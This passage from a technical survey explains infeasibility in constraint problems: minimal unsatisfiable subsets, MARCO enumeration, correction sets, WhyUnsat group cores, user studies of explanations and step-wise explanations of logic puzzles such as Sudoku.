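A short explanation is easier to read, so a program might look for the MUS with the fewest members. This is much harder than finding any one MUS, which deletion can do in at most n checks. Dev Gupta and colleagues report that finding a smallest core is "hard for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy". The first level includes SAT, where a solution may be hard to find but is quick to check. A proposed small core is hard even to check, because this requires a second search to establish that no assignment satisfies it.

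The hitting-set duality gives a way to find a smallest MUS. Every MUS hits every correction set, so no MUS can be smaller than the smallest set that hits the correction sets found so far. A program can collect a few correction sets, compute a smallest hitting set for them and test it. If the hitting set is unsatisfiable, it is a smallest MUS. If it is satisfiable, the program extends it to a maximal relaxation, which gives another correction set, and tries again.

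For the car, suppose the program has found {c3, c5}, {c2, c5} and {c2, c3, c4}. No single wish hits all three, so every MUS has at least two members. The pair {c2, c3} hits them all and is unsatisfiable, so the search can stop. If the program had first picked {c2, c5}, which also hits all three but is satisfiable, it would have needed another round. Either way, the buyer gets the shortest explanation, but it still leaves out the budget.

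### Listing every conflict with MARCO

Some programs list all the MUSes so that a person or another program can choose among them. Dev Gupta and colleagues give as one reason that some conflicts are easier to understand than others. A direct method would test every subset of the constraints, but the number of subsets grows from 32 for five wishes to more than a billion for thirty.

The *MARCO* algorithm, which Liffiton and colleagues describe, reduces the work by keeping a map of the subsets it has already settled. It relies on two facts. If a set is unsatisfiable, so is every larger set that contains it. If a set is satisfiable, so is every smaller set inside it. The algorithm repeats four steps:

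1. Pick a subset that the map does not yet cover, the *seed*.
2. Check whether the seed is satisfiable.
3. If it is unsatisfiable, shrink it to a MUS, for example by deletion. If it is satisfiable, grow it to a maximal relaxation by adding constraints while they fit.
4. Mark everything above the MUS, or everything below the relaxation, as settled.

The map is a SAT formula with one true/false variable per constraint for whether a subset includes it. After finding {c2, c3}, MARCO adds the clause "leave out c2 or leave out c3", which settles eight of the 32 subsets. After finding the relaxation {c1, c3, c4}, it adds "include c2 or include c5", since any subset with neither lies inside the relaxation. A SAT solver finds each new seed by solving this formula. When the formula has no solution, every subset is settled.

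Suppose MARCO always picks a seed that cannot be enlarged without becoming a subset whose satisfiability is already known. On the car order, it could start with all five wishes and shrink them to {c2, c3}. The next seed, {c1, c2, c4, c5}, shrinks to {c1, c4, c5}. The seeds {c1, c2, c5} and {c1, c3, c5} are already MUSes, and the remaining five seeds are the maximal relaxations. The search takes nine rounds because each round produces exactly one new MUS or maximal relaxation. If MARCO shrinks seeds by deletion, the nine rounds need 24 satisfiability checks. That is only slightly fewer than the 32 needed to test every subset, but the difference grows quickly with the number of constraints.

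An older algorithm, CAMUS, computes all the correction sets first and derives the MUSes from them as hitting sets. If there are too many correction sets, it may never output a MUS. MARCO produces its first MUS in about the time needed to extract a single one and continues at a generally steady rate, so a user can stop it at any point. The modelling system CPMpy includes a version of MARCO that can return MUSes, correction sets or both. It has an option to favour large seeds, which are more likely to be unsatisfiable and so lead to MUSes.

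Later researchers have tried to find each MUS with less computation. In *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, Bendík, Černá and Beneš (2018) note that larger seeds generally take longer to shrink, so their algorithm, ReMUS, looks for the next seed within a subset of the previous one. In their tests, ReMUS needed fewer satisfiability checks than MARCO.

### Valid reasons that mislead

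A minimal conflict is always logically correct, but Gerhard Friedrich argued in 2004 that it can still give a *spurious* explanation. His argument concerns the question "Why does this variable have this value?", which a program can answer by adding the denial of the value and finding a minimal conflict. The lecture slides *Explanations in recommender systems* illustrate the argument with another car, with two optional packages. The recreation package includes a rear video camera. The business package normally includes parking sensors in the rear bumper, which are incompatible with the recreation package. Either the camera or the sensors provide the function "easy parking".

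A customer orders both packages and gets a car with a camera and no sensors. If the customer asks why the car has easy parking, there are two minimal explanations. The first is "because you ordered the recreation package", which is how this car got the function. The second is "because you ordered the business package". This is also a valid deduction, because a customer with the business package gets the camera if they add the recreation package and the sensors if they don't. Either one provides easy parking, so the explanation doesn't need to mention the recreation package.

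The second explanation suggests that the business package supplies the parking aid in this car, which it does not. Its deduction has to allow for a different car with sensors and no camera. Asking what would happen if the customer cancelled a package does not reveal the problem, because the car would still have easy parking whichever one was cancelled.

Friedrich requires an explanation not only to imply the value but also to use constraints whose every solution agrees with the one the customer was given on the relevant variables. The business-package explanation fails because one of its solutions is the car with no camera. The recreation-package explanation leaves open whether the car has the sensors, so it passes only if they do not count as relevant. The definition therefore depends on a judgement about relevance. Papadopoulos reports that Friedrich's algorithm builds on the same ideas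 as QuickXplain and that Friedrich considers the added computation acceptable.

O'Sullivan and colleagues cite Friedrich for the general point that explanations based on minimal conflicts can mislead. But Friedrich's argument concerns only a value in a solution that the customer already has. The impossible order has no solution, so the objection does not apply to the four MUSes of the first car.

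### When removing a conflict is not enough

The more serious difficulty with the impossible order is that a buyer who sees the conflict {c1, c2, c5} will naturally conclude that dropping one of the three constraints solves the problem. O'Sullivan and colleagues point out that it does not. If the buyer drops the roof rack, the convertible and leather seats still exceed the budget. If the buyer instead drops the leather seats or raises the budget, the roof rack still clashes with the convertible. No single concession can make this order possible, because the conflicts {c2, c3} and {c1, c4, c5} share no constraint and a repair has to relax at least one from each.

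The program could show a new conflict after each concession, but the buyer may then give up more than necessary. Suppose the buyer drops the roof rack, sees the conflict {c1, c4, c5} and drops the CD player, then sees {c1, c3, c5} and gives up the budget limit. The order is now possible, but the buyer could have kept the CD player, since removing the budget limit also resolves the earlier conflict.

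A preferred conflict has the same problem. The buyer who ranked leather seats first would see {c1, c4, c5} and might give up the CD player, only to find that the order still fails. The ranking ensures that the explanation covers wishes the buyer cares about, but it still shows only one of the four conflicts.

Showing the buyer all the conflicts might be practical when there are four, but in general there are far too many. By a theorem of Emanuel Sperner, n constraints can have at most "n choose n/2" MUSes, with n/2 rounded down, and at most that many maximal relaxations. The limit is 10 for the five wishes and 184,756 for twenty constraints. If a buyer wants twenty options at 100 each and has a fixed budget of 1,000, every choice of ten options is a maximal relaxation, which reaches the limit, and every choice of eleven is a MUS, which makes 167,960 MUSes. Previti, Mencía and colleagues say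 in *Improving MCS Enumeration via Caching* that listing all the correction sets is often impossible too.

Faster enumeration does not help a reader when there are already more MUSes than they can use. In *Graph Pruning for Enumeration of Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets*, Lymperopoulos and Liu (2024) ran several algorithms on random SAT formulas of about 700 clauses. In five seconds, MARCO found 1,146 MUSes on average and ReMUS found 5,188. They also trained a neural network to remove clauses before the search, which raised ReMUS's average to 6,056 at the risk of destroying some MUSes. A buyer needs a handful of MUSes at most, although a program that uses them to refine its own analysis can benefit from thousands.

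### A few corrections, with reasons

O'Sullivan and colleagues propose showing a small selection of relaxations, each with its correction set. The selection must be *representative*. This means that every wish the buyer could keep in some maximal relaxation appears in at least one of the relaxations shown, and every wish in some minimal correction set appears in at least one of the correction sets shown.

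A selection of relaxations that meets only one of the two conditions can mislead the buyer. If the program shows only the first three rows of the table, each wish appears among those the buyer can keep, but the CD player is never among those to give up, so the buyer may not realise that leather seats are possible within the budget. If the program shows the first, third and fifth rows instead, each wish appears at least once among those to give up. But the roof rack is given up every time, so the buyer may wrongly conclude that a roof rack is impossible.

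The first, fourth and fifth rows meet both conditions:

- keep the convertible, CD player and leather seats, and give up the budget and roof rack;
- keep the budget, roof rack and CD player, and give up the convertible and leather seats;
- keep the budget and leather seats, and give up the other three.

No two rows would be enough here. O'Sullivan and colleagues prove that a representative selection from which no row can be dropped never has more rows than there are soft constraints. The buyer with twenty options would therefore see at most twenty rows instead of 184,756. Two rows are enough in that case, one with any ten options and one with the other ten.

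Computing such a selection can still take a long time. Even if every satisfiability check were fast, deciding whether a given wish belongs to any minimal correction set would be NP-complete, meaning as hard as SAT. O'Sullivan and colleagues tested their algorithm on random problems with fifteen true/false variables. For most settings it returned far fewer explanations than a full enumeration and took far less time. It saved less time when some wish belonged to no correction set, because it then had to find all the correction sets to be sure. The experiments measured only the number of explanations and the computing time, so the claim that a representative selection keeps buyers from drawing false conclusions rests on examples like the car.

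If the program has the buyer's ranking, it can show one preferred correction and skip the enumeration. FastDiag, a 2012 algorithm modelled on QuickXplain, finds that correction without computing any conflicts first. Other methods suggest changing a choice instead of dropping it. Dev Gupta and colleagues call these suggestions *corrective explanations*.

A correction does not include a reason. A buyer who reads "give up the roof rack and the leather seats" knows what to do but not why, and may suspect that the dealer just wants to sell a different car. The conflicts can provide the missing reasons. Bendík and colleagues note that adding any omitted wish back to a maximal relaxation makes it unsatisfiable, and that the added wish is essential to the failure. The program can then extract a MUS from the unsatisfiable set. Apart from the added wish, this MUS will contain only wishes the buyer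 is keeping.

If the buyer keeps the budget, convertible and CD player, adding back the roof rack gives the core {c2, c3}. The roof rack has to go because the car is a convertible. Adding back the leather seats instead gives either {c1, c3, c5} or {c1, c4, c5}. The seats have to go because the seats and either the convertible or the CD player would together cost 3,100, which is over budget.

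## Unsatisfiable cores for industrial schedules, and whether people can use them

A car buyer can check a conflict among five wishes by hand, but an industrial schedule may have hundreds of user-level constraints, each of which software translates into hundreds or thousands of clauses. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues built WhyUnsat to find unsatisfiable cores in problems of this size. Their first example is the schedule with 200 tasks and 1.5 million clauses from the opening section. The SAT solver Kissat takes about six seconds to prove that no valid schedule exists. WhyUnsat takes 6.2 seconds to find eight user-level constraints that conflict, and another 2.3 seconds to prove that all eight are needed for the conflict.

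### Cores made of whole constraints

The algorithms in the previous section could work directly on the 1.5 million clauses, but few users could read the result. *COINS*, which describes an early interactive solving system, warns that only a specialist can correctly interpret conflicts stated as low-level constraints. WhyUnsat therefore looks for a *group core*. It groups all the clauses from one user-level constraint and keeps or drops each group as a whole. A group core is minimal if dropping any one group makes the rest of the core satisfiable. The eight constraints in the example produce about 592,000 clauses, more than a third of the whole problem, but the user reads only eight lines.

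Finding a minimal core of clauses and looking up where they came from does not always give a minimal group core. Suppose a problem has three constraints:

- constraint 1 produces the clauses (x or y) and (x or z);
- constraint 2 produces (not x) and (not z);
- constraint 3 produces (not y).

The clauses (x or y), (not x) and (not y) form a minimal core, and they come from all three constraints. But the conflict doesn't need constraint 3, because constraints 1 and 2 alone also produce (x or z), (not x) and (not z), which cannot all be true.

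### How WhyUnsat works

WhyUnsat starts with the clauses and ignores the groups. Kissat solves the problem and writes a proof log, a record of its deductions that another program can check. Writing the log slows the solver by less than 2% on average. DPR-trim then extracts from the log a set of input clauses that is unsatisfiable by itself. WhyUnsat can give these clauses back to Kissat, which usually finds a proof that needs fewer. By default, it repeats this until a round removes less than 20% of the clauses. If the user's own solver wrote a proof when it first reported the failure, WhyUnsat can start from that proof.

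WhyUnsat next maps the remaining clauses back to user-level constraints. Some clauses have more than one possible origin, like the one in the flatmates' problem that stops Ben and Cleo from both cooking on Monday. Finding a small set of constraints that accounts for every clause is another hitting-set problem. WhyUnsat uses a greedy method that first takes every constraint that is the only possible origin of some clause, then repeatedly adds the constraint that accounts for the most clauses not yet accounted for. The result may not be the smallest possible set, but the method is fast, and WhyUnsat shows the user this first list immediately.

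Finally, WhyUnsat shortens the list with the deletion algorithm, running many tests in parallel. Whenever a test shows that a constraint is superfluous, WhyUnsat deletes it, interrupts the other tests and restarts them without it. It has to restart them because two constraints may each be superfluous while the other is present. For example, an order with a budget, a convertible, a CD player and leather seats still fails if only the convertible or only the CD player is removed, but it becomes possible if both are.

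### Comparison with older tools

Two older programs, MUSer2 and HaifaHLMUC, also find group cores. MUSer2 gives each constraint an extra variable that switches its clauses on and off, so that one solver can run all the tests. These variables can slow the solver down. In one comparison, the solver CaDiCaL took 43 seconds on average to refute a timetabling problem without them and 225 seconds with them.

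Nieuwenhuis and colleagues ran all three tools on 20 unsatisfiable problems from each of three families, with a limit of ten minutes per problem. The table gives each tool's average time, in seconds, to find a core and prove it minimal. A run that did not finish counts as 600 seconds.

| Problem family | WhyUnsat | MUSer2 | HaifaHLMUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | 40.4 | 187.3 | no useful result |
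| Timetabling | 9.2 | 307 | 134.5 |
| Event planning | 46.7 | 14.1 | 600 |

WhyUnsat was the only tool to finish all 60 problems, but MUSer2 was faster on seven of the scheduling problems and HaifaHLMUC on eight of the timetabling problems, sometimes finishing in a tenth of a second. Their average times are high mainly because they failed completely on other problems.

WhyUnsat also ran on 16 processor cores, and each tool used a different SAT solver, so the experiment compares complete tools and not just their algorithms. The problems were the kind that WhyUnsat's builders had designed it for. They acknowledge that it is unsuitable for analysing circuits, which involves thousands of constraints with about three clauses each, and that the older tools excel at this.

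### Two minimal cores for the same failure

WhyUnsat found a core of three constraints for 18 of the 20 event-planning problems, and cores of six and seven for the other two. MUSer2 found cores of 11 to 24 constraints for the same problems. The difference surprised Nieuwenhuis and colleagues, who checked the results in several ways. Both tools were right, because each problem fails for at least two independent reasons, one involving a few constraints and one involving many, and both cores are minimal.

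A reader given the 24-constraint core has to work through all of it and never learns that a handful of constraints also clash. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) notes the same problem in optimisation software, where the length of an explanation depends on which core the program builds it from.

Nieuwenhuis and colleagues conjecture that the greedy mapping steers WhyUnsat towards the short cores. But its first lists for these problems still had 15 to 26 constraints, so a user who stopped there, after 3.5 seconds on average, would not have seen the short core. Reducing the list took much longer because the solver's tests became harder as the set shrank. MUSer2 was faster here because the long cores were easy to refute. A short core can therefore be hard to refute, and someone who reads its three constraints may still not see why they are incompatible.

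### Why the eight constraints clash

The eight constraints from the 200-task schedule show how much work a core can leave to the reader. Four of them describe tasks, each of which can run on machine 3 or machine 6:

| Task | Must run between hours | Hours on machine 3 | Hours on machine 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 20 and 50 | 10 | 12 |
| 137 | 20 and 50 | 11 | 12 |
| 191 | 30 and 50 | 11 | 12 |
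| 199 | 30 and 50 | 11 | 12 |

Three more constraints state that machine 3 can run only one task at a time, that machine 6 has the same limit, and that task 112 must end before task 137 starts. The remaining constraint is a "basic" one containing the general rules of the scheduling problem.

No two of these constraints obviously conflict. The contradiction takes four steps to derive:

1. Tasks 191 and 199 have to run in the 20 hours between hour 30 and hour 50. Together they would need 22 hours on machine 3 or 24 hours on machine 6, so they cannot share a machine. Each machine gets one of them.
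2. Tasks 112 and 137 cannot share a machine either. That machine would have to run three tasks in the 30 hours between hour 20 and hour 50, and they would need 32 hours on machine 3 or 36 on machine 6. Each machine therefore also gets one of these two tasks.
3. Task 112 starts at hour 20 at the earliest and takes at least 10 hours. Task 137 has to wait for it, so it cannot start before hour 30.
4. Task 137 and whichever of tasks 191 and 199 is on its machine must now both fit between hour 30 and hour 50. They need 22 hours on machine 3 or 24 on machine 6, and only 20 are available.

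Without the rule that task 112 comes first, all four tasks would fit. Machine 3 could run task 112 from hour 20 to hour 30 and then task 191. Machine 6 could run task 137 from hour 20 to hour 32 and then task 199.

WhyUnsat prints the eight constraints but not this argument. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues say that, in their industrial experience, a knowledgeable user can often understand the failure from the first list alone. That is plausible for eight constraints, but most of their cores were longer. Half of the scheduling cores had at least 22 constraints, and half of the timetabling cores had at least 43.

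Using larger groups of constraints can make a core easier to read. Lauffer and Topcu try this in *Human-Understandable Explanations of Infeasibility for Resource-Constrained Scheduling Problems*, on a schedule for six astronauts on the International Space Station. Six laboratory tasks must follow one another within a 12-hour day, which they fill exactly at 120 minutes each. Lauffer and Topcu make the schedule impossible by lengthening each task to 121 minutes, so that the tasks need 726 minutes and only 720 are available.

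Lauffer and Topcu then compute cores at three levels of detail: individual constraints, whole tasks, and sentences a planner might write. The first core lists the five rules that put one laboratory task before the next, and the second lists the six tasks. The third contains two sentences, which say that laboratory tasks must happen in sequence and that the schedule runs from 6am to 6pm. A planner who reads these two sentences can find the problem with one multiplication, but has to remember how long a laboratory task takes, because none of the three cores includes it. Larger groups also lose detail. If only one of the five ordering rules caused the conflict, the sentence about the sequence would not show which. Lauffer and Topcu did not test the three versions on users.

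### Experiments with readers

Danas, Nelson and colleagues tested cores on people in *User Studies of Principled Model Finder Output*. They used Alloy, a program that searches for examples satisfying a written specification. Their specification described a cat club whose members were exactly the "connections" of a cat called Kitty Bacon, meaning his friends, their friends and so on. Students on a university logic course had to explain why Kitty Bacon could never be in the club, then choose the best of three corrections or make none.

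For 28 students, Alloy highlighted a minimal core with three parts: the rule that no cat is its own friend, the definition of connections, and the definition of the club. The correct change was to add Kitty Bacon to the definition of the club. Another 35 students saw *provenance*, which starts from one example and highlights what makes a fact true or false in it. Provenance highlighted fewer parts of the specification and left out the rule about self-friendship.

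Twenty-two (79%) of the students with the core chose the correct change, compared with 23 (66%) of those with provenance. Half the core group partly blamed the self-friendship rule, but only one student tried to change it. Six students in the provenance group, and none in the core group, chose to change the definition of connections, which would have spoiled an earlier part of the exercise. Danas and colleagues suspect that the additional highlighting made students think about the specification as a whole. But in groups this small, the difference in correct answers could easily be due to chance.

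In their second experiment, Danas and colleagues paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to read plain-English specifications of an address book or a grade book. After some training, the workers saw a forbidden situation and had to name the constraint that ruled it out. The results include only the 192 of 320 workers who had done well enough in training.

| Specification | Correct with a core | Correct with provenance |
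|---|---|---|
| Address book | 9 of 49 (18%) | 25 of 46 (54%) |
| Grade book | 23 of 53 (43%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |

These differences are statistically significant, but the task favoured provenance. Workers had to name a single constraint. A core is poorly suited to this because the contradiction depends on every constraint in it, whereas provenance highlighted only one constraint in the address book and two in the grade book. Even so, 46% of the workers who saw just one highlighted constraint named a different one.

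Neither experiment included a group that was given no explanation, so they cannot show whether a core is better than nothing. They do support the more modest conclusion of Danas and colleagues that "merely appealing to elegant mathematical properties for output is insufficient". The participants were not professional users of such tools. The researchers had tried to recruit experts by handing out well over a hundred short surveys at a specialist conference, but received only two replies.

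Research on *ontologies*, which are sets of logical statements about categories, has looked more closely at what makes a minimal set hard to follow. A *justification* is a minimal set of these statements, called axioms, from which a conclusion follows. It corresponds to a minimal conflict with the denial of the conclusion as a hard constraint. A simplified example from this research has four axioms:

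- anything whose violence levels are all high is R-rated;
- everything R-rated is a movie;
- only movies have violence levels;
- no person is a movie.

It follows that people cannot exist, because everything must be a movie. Something with a violence level is a movie by the third axiom. Something without one has no violence level that is not high, so by the first axiom it is R-rated and therefore a movie. A reader who does not work out that everything is a movie will probably think the program has made a mistake.

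*The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (Horridge, Bail and colleagues, 2011) scores justifications on features likely to make them difficult, such as the variety of axiom types. It then tests the scores in experiments with people who use OWL, a standard language for ontologies. Such experiments can show which justifications are hard to understand, but not whether seeing one helps someone repair an ontology.

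### Repairing the schedule

Applied researchers have concentrated on *feasibility restoration*, which means changing an impossible problem so that it has a solution again. In *Human-Centred Feasibility Restoration* (2021), Senthooran, Klapperstueck and colleagues worked on a system that arranges equipment in industrial plants. The existing methods they tried for listing cores made users wait a long time and gave them hundreds of minimal unsatisfiable subsets (MUSes), which overwhelmed them and did not show how to repair the plan.

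Their alternative method measures how far each limit would have to move. It turns a limit such as "task 199 ends by hour 50" into "task 199 ends by hour 50 + s", where s is a *slack variable* that cannot be negative. The solver first minimises the number of limits that need slack and then the total amount of slack. For the eight constraints above, it could suggest letting task 199 end two hours late, at hour 52. Tasks 191 and 199 could then run one after the other on machine 3, leaving machine 6 for tasks 112 and 137.

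Finding a repair with the fewest changes can be much faster than listing cores. On a plant with 19 pieces of equipment and four deliberate conflicts, it took 13 seconds, while listing all eight cores took more than three hours. But the user sees only one repair and may prefer another, so the system can also display the cores and let the user choose which constraints to relax. The solver then calculates how much to relax them. Senthooran and colleagues evaluated speed and drew on their own experience as users. They say that their graphical displays of conflicts still "require user evaluation to prove their usefulness".

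Changing limits can also save more of the original plan than dropping constraints. In *Modeling and Explaining an Industrial Workforce Allocation and Scheduling Problem*, Bleukx, Boumazouza and colleagues (2025) simulated 4,663 disruptions to the aircraft-manufacturing schedules mentioned in the opening section, using scenarios they designed with the planners. The schedules had about 68 tasks per shift. Minimal cores averaged 4.5 constraints and took about a second to find. Searching for the smallest core took twice as long, failed to finish in 6% of cases and reduced the average only to 4.4.

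The smallest correction set dropped 6.3 tasks on average if the starting times stayed fixed. Letting tasks move in time would reduce that to about one, but 17 to 23 tasks would start at a different time and 8 to 23 would go to a different team, depending on which kind of change the solver tried hardest to avoid. A planner who saw only the correction set would therefore overestimate how much work had to be cancelled. Bleukx and colleagues were still setting up a user study when they published these results.

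*Investigating Explanations of Infeasibility for Test Laboratory Scheduling Problems* (Aliu, 2025) comes closest to providing evidence from working schedulers. Industrial test laboratories have to fit new projects around existing ones, whose times schedulers have often fixed. When no valid schedule exists, Aliu's program shows which constraints conflict and suggests changes, such as postponing a deadline or letting a fixed project move. Schedulers at a partner company used it in their daily work for several weeks. They had previously resolved these conflicts by trial and error, which took between half an hour and several days. With the program, it reportedly took them only minutes to get a list of projects to release.

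Aliu's own measurements on two real schedules are less consistent. The first suggestion of projects to release took under two minutes for one laboratory, but for the other it took 110 minutes with one method and 319 with another. The schedulers' feedback was informal, had no comparison group, and came from an unstated number of people. It shows that they found the program useful enough to adopt, but not how much time it saved or whether its usefulness came from the explanations or the suggested repairs. The schedulers wanted both, because they needed to understand the reasons for a suggested change before deciding whether to accept it.

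## Step-wise explanations of logic puzzles

WhyUnsat found eight conflicting constraints in the 200-task schedule, but the reader still has to work out the four deductions that show why they conflict. A *step-wise explanation* presents such deductions as a sequence of small steps, each of which derives something new from a few constraints and from facts established in earlier steps. Researchers developed the method on logic puzzles, which have a single solution that a careful person can reach without guessing.

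*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns, 2023) traces the idea to work by Mohammed Sqalli and Eugene Freuder in 1996. Sqalli and Freuder gave a solver inference rules written specially for logic puzzles, with a text template for each rule, so that it could print a sentence explaining each deduction. But the harder rules covered only combinations of constraints that someone had programmed in advance. The method that Bogaerts and colleagues published in 2020 works with any kind of constraint and finds the useful combinations itself, without a list of rules.

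### One step on a small Sudoku

An *explanation step* has three parts: a set E of known facts, a set S of constraints, and a set N of new facts that hold in every solution of E and S together. The usual notation is E ∧ S ⇒ N. A step is *non-redundant* if removing any fact from E or any constraint from S would mean that N no longer follows.

In a 4×4 Sudoku, each row, each column and each 2×2 block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. The following puzzle has five given numbers and one solution:

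| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | | | | 4 |
| **Row 2** | | | 1 | |
| **Row 3** | 2 | | | 3 |
| **Row 4** | 4 | | | |

The second cell of row 2 must be a 4. The top-left block needs a 4, but its upper two cells are in row 1, which already has one, and its lower-left cell is in column 1, which also has one. In this step, E contains the two given 4s, S contains the rules for row 1, column 1 and the top-left block, and N contains the new 4.

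To find the step, a program adds the denial "row 2, column 2 is not 4" to the given numbers and the twelve rules, and extracts a MUS. Every MUS must contain the denial, because the numbers and rules can all be satisfied without it. The other members of the MUS are the facts and constraints of a non-redundant step. Bogaerts and colleagues show that, conversely, each non-redundant explanation of a fact gives a MUS. A program can therefore use any existing MUS algorithm.

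The algorithm may return a different explanation of the same 4. For instance, the top-right block has its 4 in row 1, so the 4 in row 2 must be in column 1 or 2. Column 1 already has a 4, so it must be in column 2. This explanation uses the rules for row 2, column 1 and the top-right block. Replacing the block rule with the rule for column 4 also works, but the deduction then also needs the given 1 in row 2. All three explanations are non-redundant, so the program needs some other way to choose between them.

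### Costs and sequences

Bogaerts and colleagues choose steps using a *cost function*, which gives each step a number meant to reflect its difficulty. For puzzles such as Sudoku, Gamba and colleagues assign a cost of 60 to each constraint and 1 to each fact, so that steps reuse known facts where possible instead of adding constraints. The first two explanations of the 4 in row 2 each have a cost of 182, and the third has a cost of 183.

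The program builds the sequence greedily. It finds the lowest-cost step that explains a new fact, adds the conclusion to the known facts, and repeats. If only filled cells count as facts, it would not start the small Sudoku with the 4 in row 2, because placing a 4 in the third cell of row 3 costs less, at 122. Row 3 needs a 4, the bottom-left block already has one in row 4, and the last cell of row 3 is a 3, so the 4 must go in the third cell. Row 3 then has one empty cell, and filling it uses one constraint and three facts, for a cost of 63.

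One greedy run fills the eleven empty cells in eleven steps. Eight steps just complete a row, column or block, and the other three use two constraints each. The ninth step places the 4 in row 2, when the rest of that row is full, and has a cost of 63 instead of 182.

This procedure keeps each step easy but does not guarantee the best sequence, and it is unclear what "best" should mean. Bogaerts and colleagues consider minimising the difficulty of the hardest step, which ignores how many hard steps there are, and minimising the average difficulty, which a program can lower by splitting trivial steps into even smaller ones. Optimising either measure would require comparing exponentially many sequences.

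Their test cases were logic grid puzzles, in which the reader matches people, sauces, types of pasta and prices. A typical clue is "The person who chose arrabiata sauce is either Angie or Elisa". Two general rules apply in every such puzzle. *Bijectivity* means that each person has exactly one sauce and each sauce exactly one person. *Transitivity* means that if Angie chose arrabiata and the arrabiata came with farfalle, Angie ate farfalle. The penalty for a step was the number of facts and constraints in it, plus 20 for each clue. A step without clues got an extra 20 only if it combined several general rules.

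Eight puzzles from a booklet took between 111 and 123 steps each. About half the steps used a single transitivity rule, fewer than a fifth needed a clue, and none needed two clues. The average step used fewer than two known facts. A harder puzzle about pasta, which only four of the 80 researchers who tried it had solved, took 82 steps. Two of those steps combined several general rules without any clue, which never happened in the booklet puzzles. So the program found steps that were small by its own measure, which Bogaerts and colleagues based on their observations of such puzzles. They did not ask readers to rate the steps.

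### Nested explanations for hard steps

The hardest step in the pasta puzzle had a difficulty score of 28. It used three known facts, one clue and several bijectivity rules to derive that farfalle did not cost $8. Reading only this list is much like reading an unsatisfiable core. Bogaerts and colleagues explain the step by contradiction. If farfalle cost $8, rotini would have to cost $16. But Damon did not order farfalle, and together these facts violate the clue.

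In a 2021 article, Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns turned this pattern into a method, the *nested explanation*. The program takes the facts of the hard step, adds the denial of its conclusion, and builds a new sequence that leads to a contradiction using only the step's own constraints. For the 4 in row 2 of the small Sudoku, the nested explanation could be:

1. Suppose that row 2, column 2 is not 4.
2. Row 1 already has a 4, so neither of the block's upper cells is 4.
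3. Column 1 already has a 4, so the block's lower-left cell is not 4.
4. The block now has no place for a 4, which breaks its rule.

Each deduction here uses one constraint, while the original step used three. However, the explanation is longer, and the reader has to keep an assumption in mind until it leads to a contradiction.

### Finding the cheapest step

The 2020 program computed a minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) for each fact it might explain next and chose the simplest one it found. But its search did not always find the simplest MUS for a given fact. To improve its chances, the program repeated the search on larger and larger sets of constraints. It took between 15 minutes and a few hours to explain one puzzle.

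In a 2021 paper with the same title as their 2023 article, Gamba, Bogaerts and Guns replaced these searches with a single search for an *optimal constrained unsatisfiable subset* (OCUS), the lowest-weight unsatisfiable subset that meets a stated condition. The program searches among the constraints, the known facts and the denials of all the facts still to be explained. The subset must contain exactly one denial, because a conflict involving two would establish only that at least one of the two facts is true.

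Like the search for a smallest conflict in the car order, the algorithm repeatedly tests a set with a member in every correction set found so far, but it picks the cheapest such set instead of the smallest. Take the three flatmates again, who cook on different days, with Ana not on Monday and Ben before Cleo. Suppose the program has to explain that Ben cooks on Monday and that Cleo does not. With the same costs as before, and 1 for a denial, the search could go as follows:

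1. The cheapest set with exactly one denial is "Ben does not cook on Monday" alone, which costs 1. It is satisfiable. The program adds whatever else can hold, namely Ana's constraint and "Ben before Cleo". The members left out, "different days" and "Cleo cooks on Monday", form a correction set.
2. The cheapest set that hits this correction set is "Cleo cooks on Monday", which also costs 1. It is satisfiable together with everything except "Ben before Cleo", so that constraint is a correction set by itself.
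3. The cheapest set that hits both correction sets is "Cleo cooks on Monday" and "Ben before Cleo", which costs 61. It is unsatisfiable, so the search ends.

The first step is therefore that Cleo does not cook on Monday, because Ben cooks before her. No simpler step exists, because any unsatisfiable set hits every correction set and the program tests the simplest candidate first. Once this fact is known, explaining why Ben cooks on Monday takes two constraints instead of all three.

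Finding an OCUS is in theory as hard as finding a smallest conflict, but the program needs far fewer searches. For a puzzle with 150 facts, explained one per step, the older approach computes at least 11,325 MUSes, while the new one needs 150 searches. In the 2023 article, Gamba and colleagues made the new approach faster by reusing correction sets between steps and always continuing with the most promising fact. Nine logic grid puzzles then took between 23 seconds and two and a quarter minutes to explain in full, and the pasta puzzle took just under five minutes.

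Gamba and colleagues also tried 403 puzzles of various kinds, with a limit of one hour each. The best version explained 311 of them completely, the same number as a simple MUS program that often missed steps with very low scores on the cost function. On the puzzles it finished, an average step took less than half a second, which is fast enough for someone who wants one hint at a time. It ran out of time on the other 92, including 15 where it didn't reach the first step. The guarantee that each step has the lowest possible score depends on the cost function, whose weights they set by hand.

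### Comparison with human techniques

A second research group compared such explanations with the way people solve puzzles. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (Espasa, Gent and colleagues, 2021) presents Demystify, a program that explains Sudoku, Kakuro, Futoshiki and other such puzzles. Demystify prefers the MUS with the fewest constraints and prints an English sentence for each constraint in it.

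Demystify searches for small MUSes by removing a random part of the constraints and checking whether the rest is still unsatisfiable. If it removes a quarter of them, a MUS with five members has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of remaining intact, while one with 15 members has only about a 1% chance. The search therefore tends to find small MUSes but does not guarantee the smallest.

The size of a MUS depends on how the constraints are written. If "all cells in this row differ" were one constraint, every deduction from a single row would have size 1, including some that players consider advanced. So Espasa and colleagues split the rule into small constraints such as "these two cells cannot both be 5". That made one of the easiest deductions look very hard. When only one cell in a row can still be 5, a player sees at once that it must be 5, but proving this from the small constraints took an extremely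 large MUS. They fixed this by adding the constraint "at least one cell in this row is 5", which doesn't change the puzzle's solutions but does change which steps the program rates as easy.

Espasa and colleagues tested the explanations on worked examples from published puzzle guides. For each example, they used Demystify to explain one of the guide's deductions and checked whether the explanation used the same constraints as the guide. They report a match in 89% of cases on average, but this average gives every guide the same weight, whether it teaches two techniques or 29. If each technique counts equally, Demystify matched 123 out of 160, or 77%. This count corrects one row of the results in which the two figures are evidently swapped.

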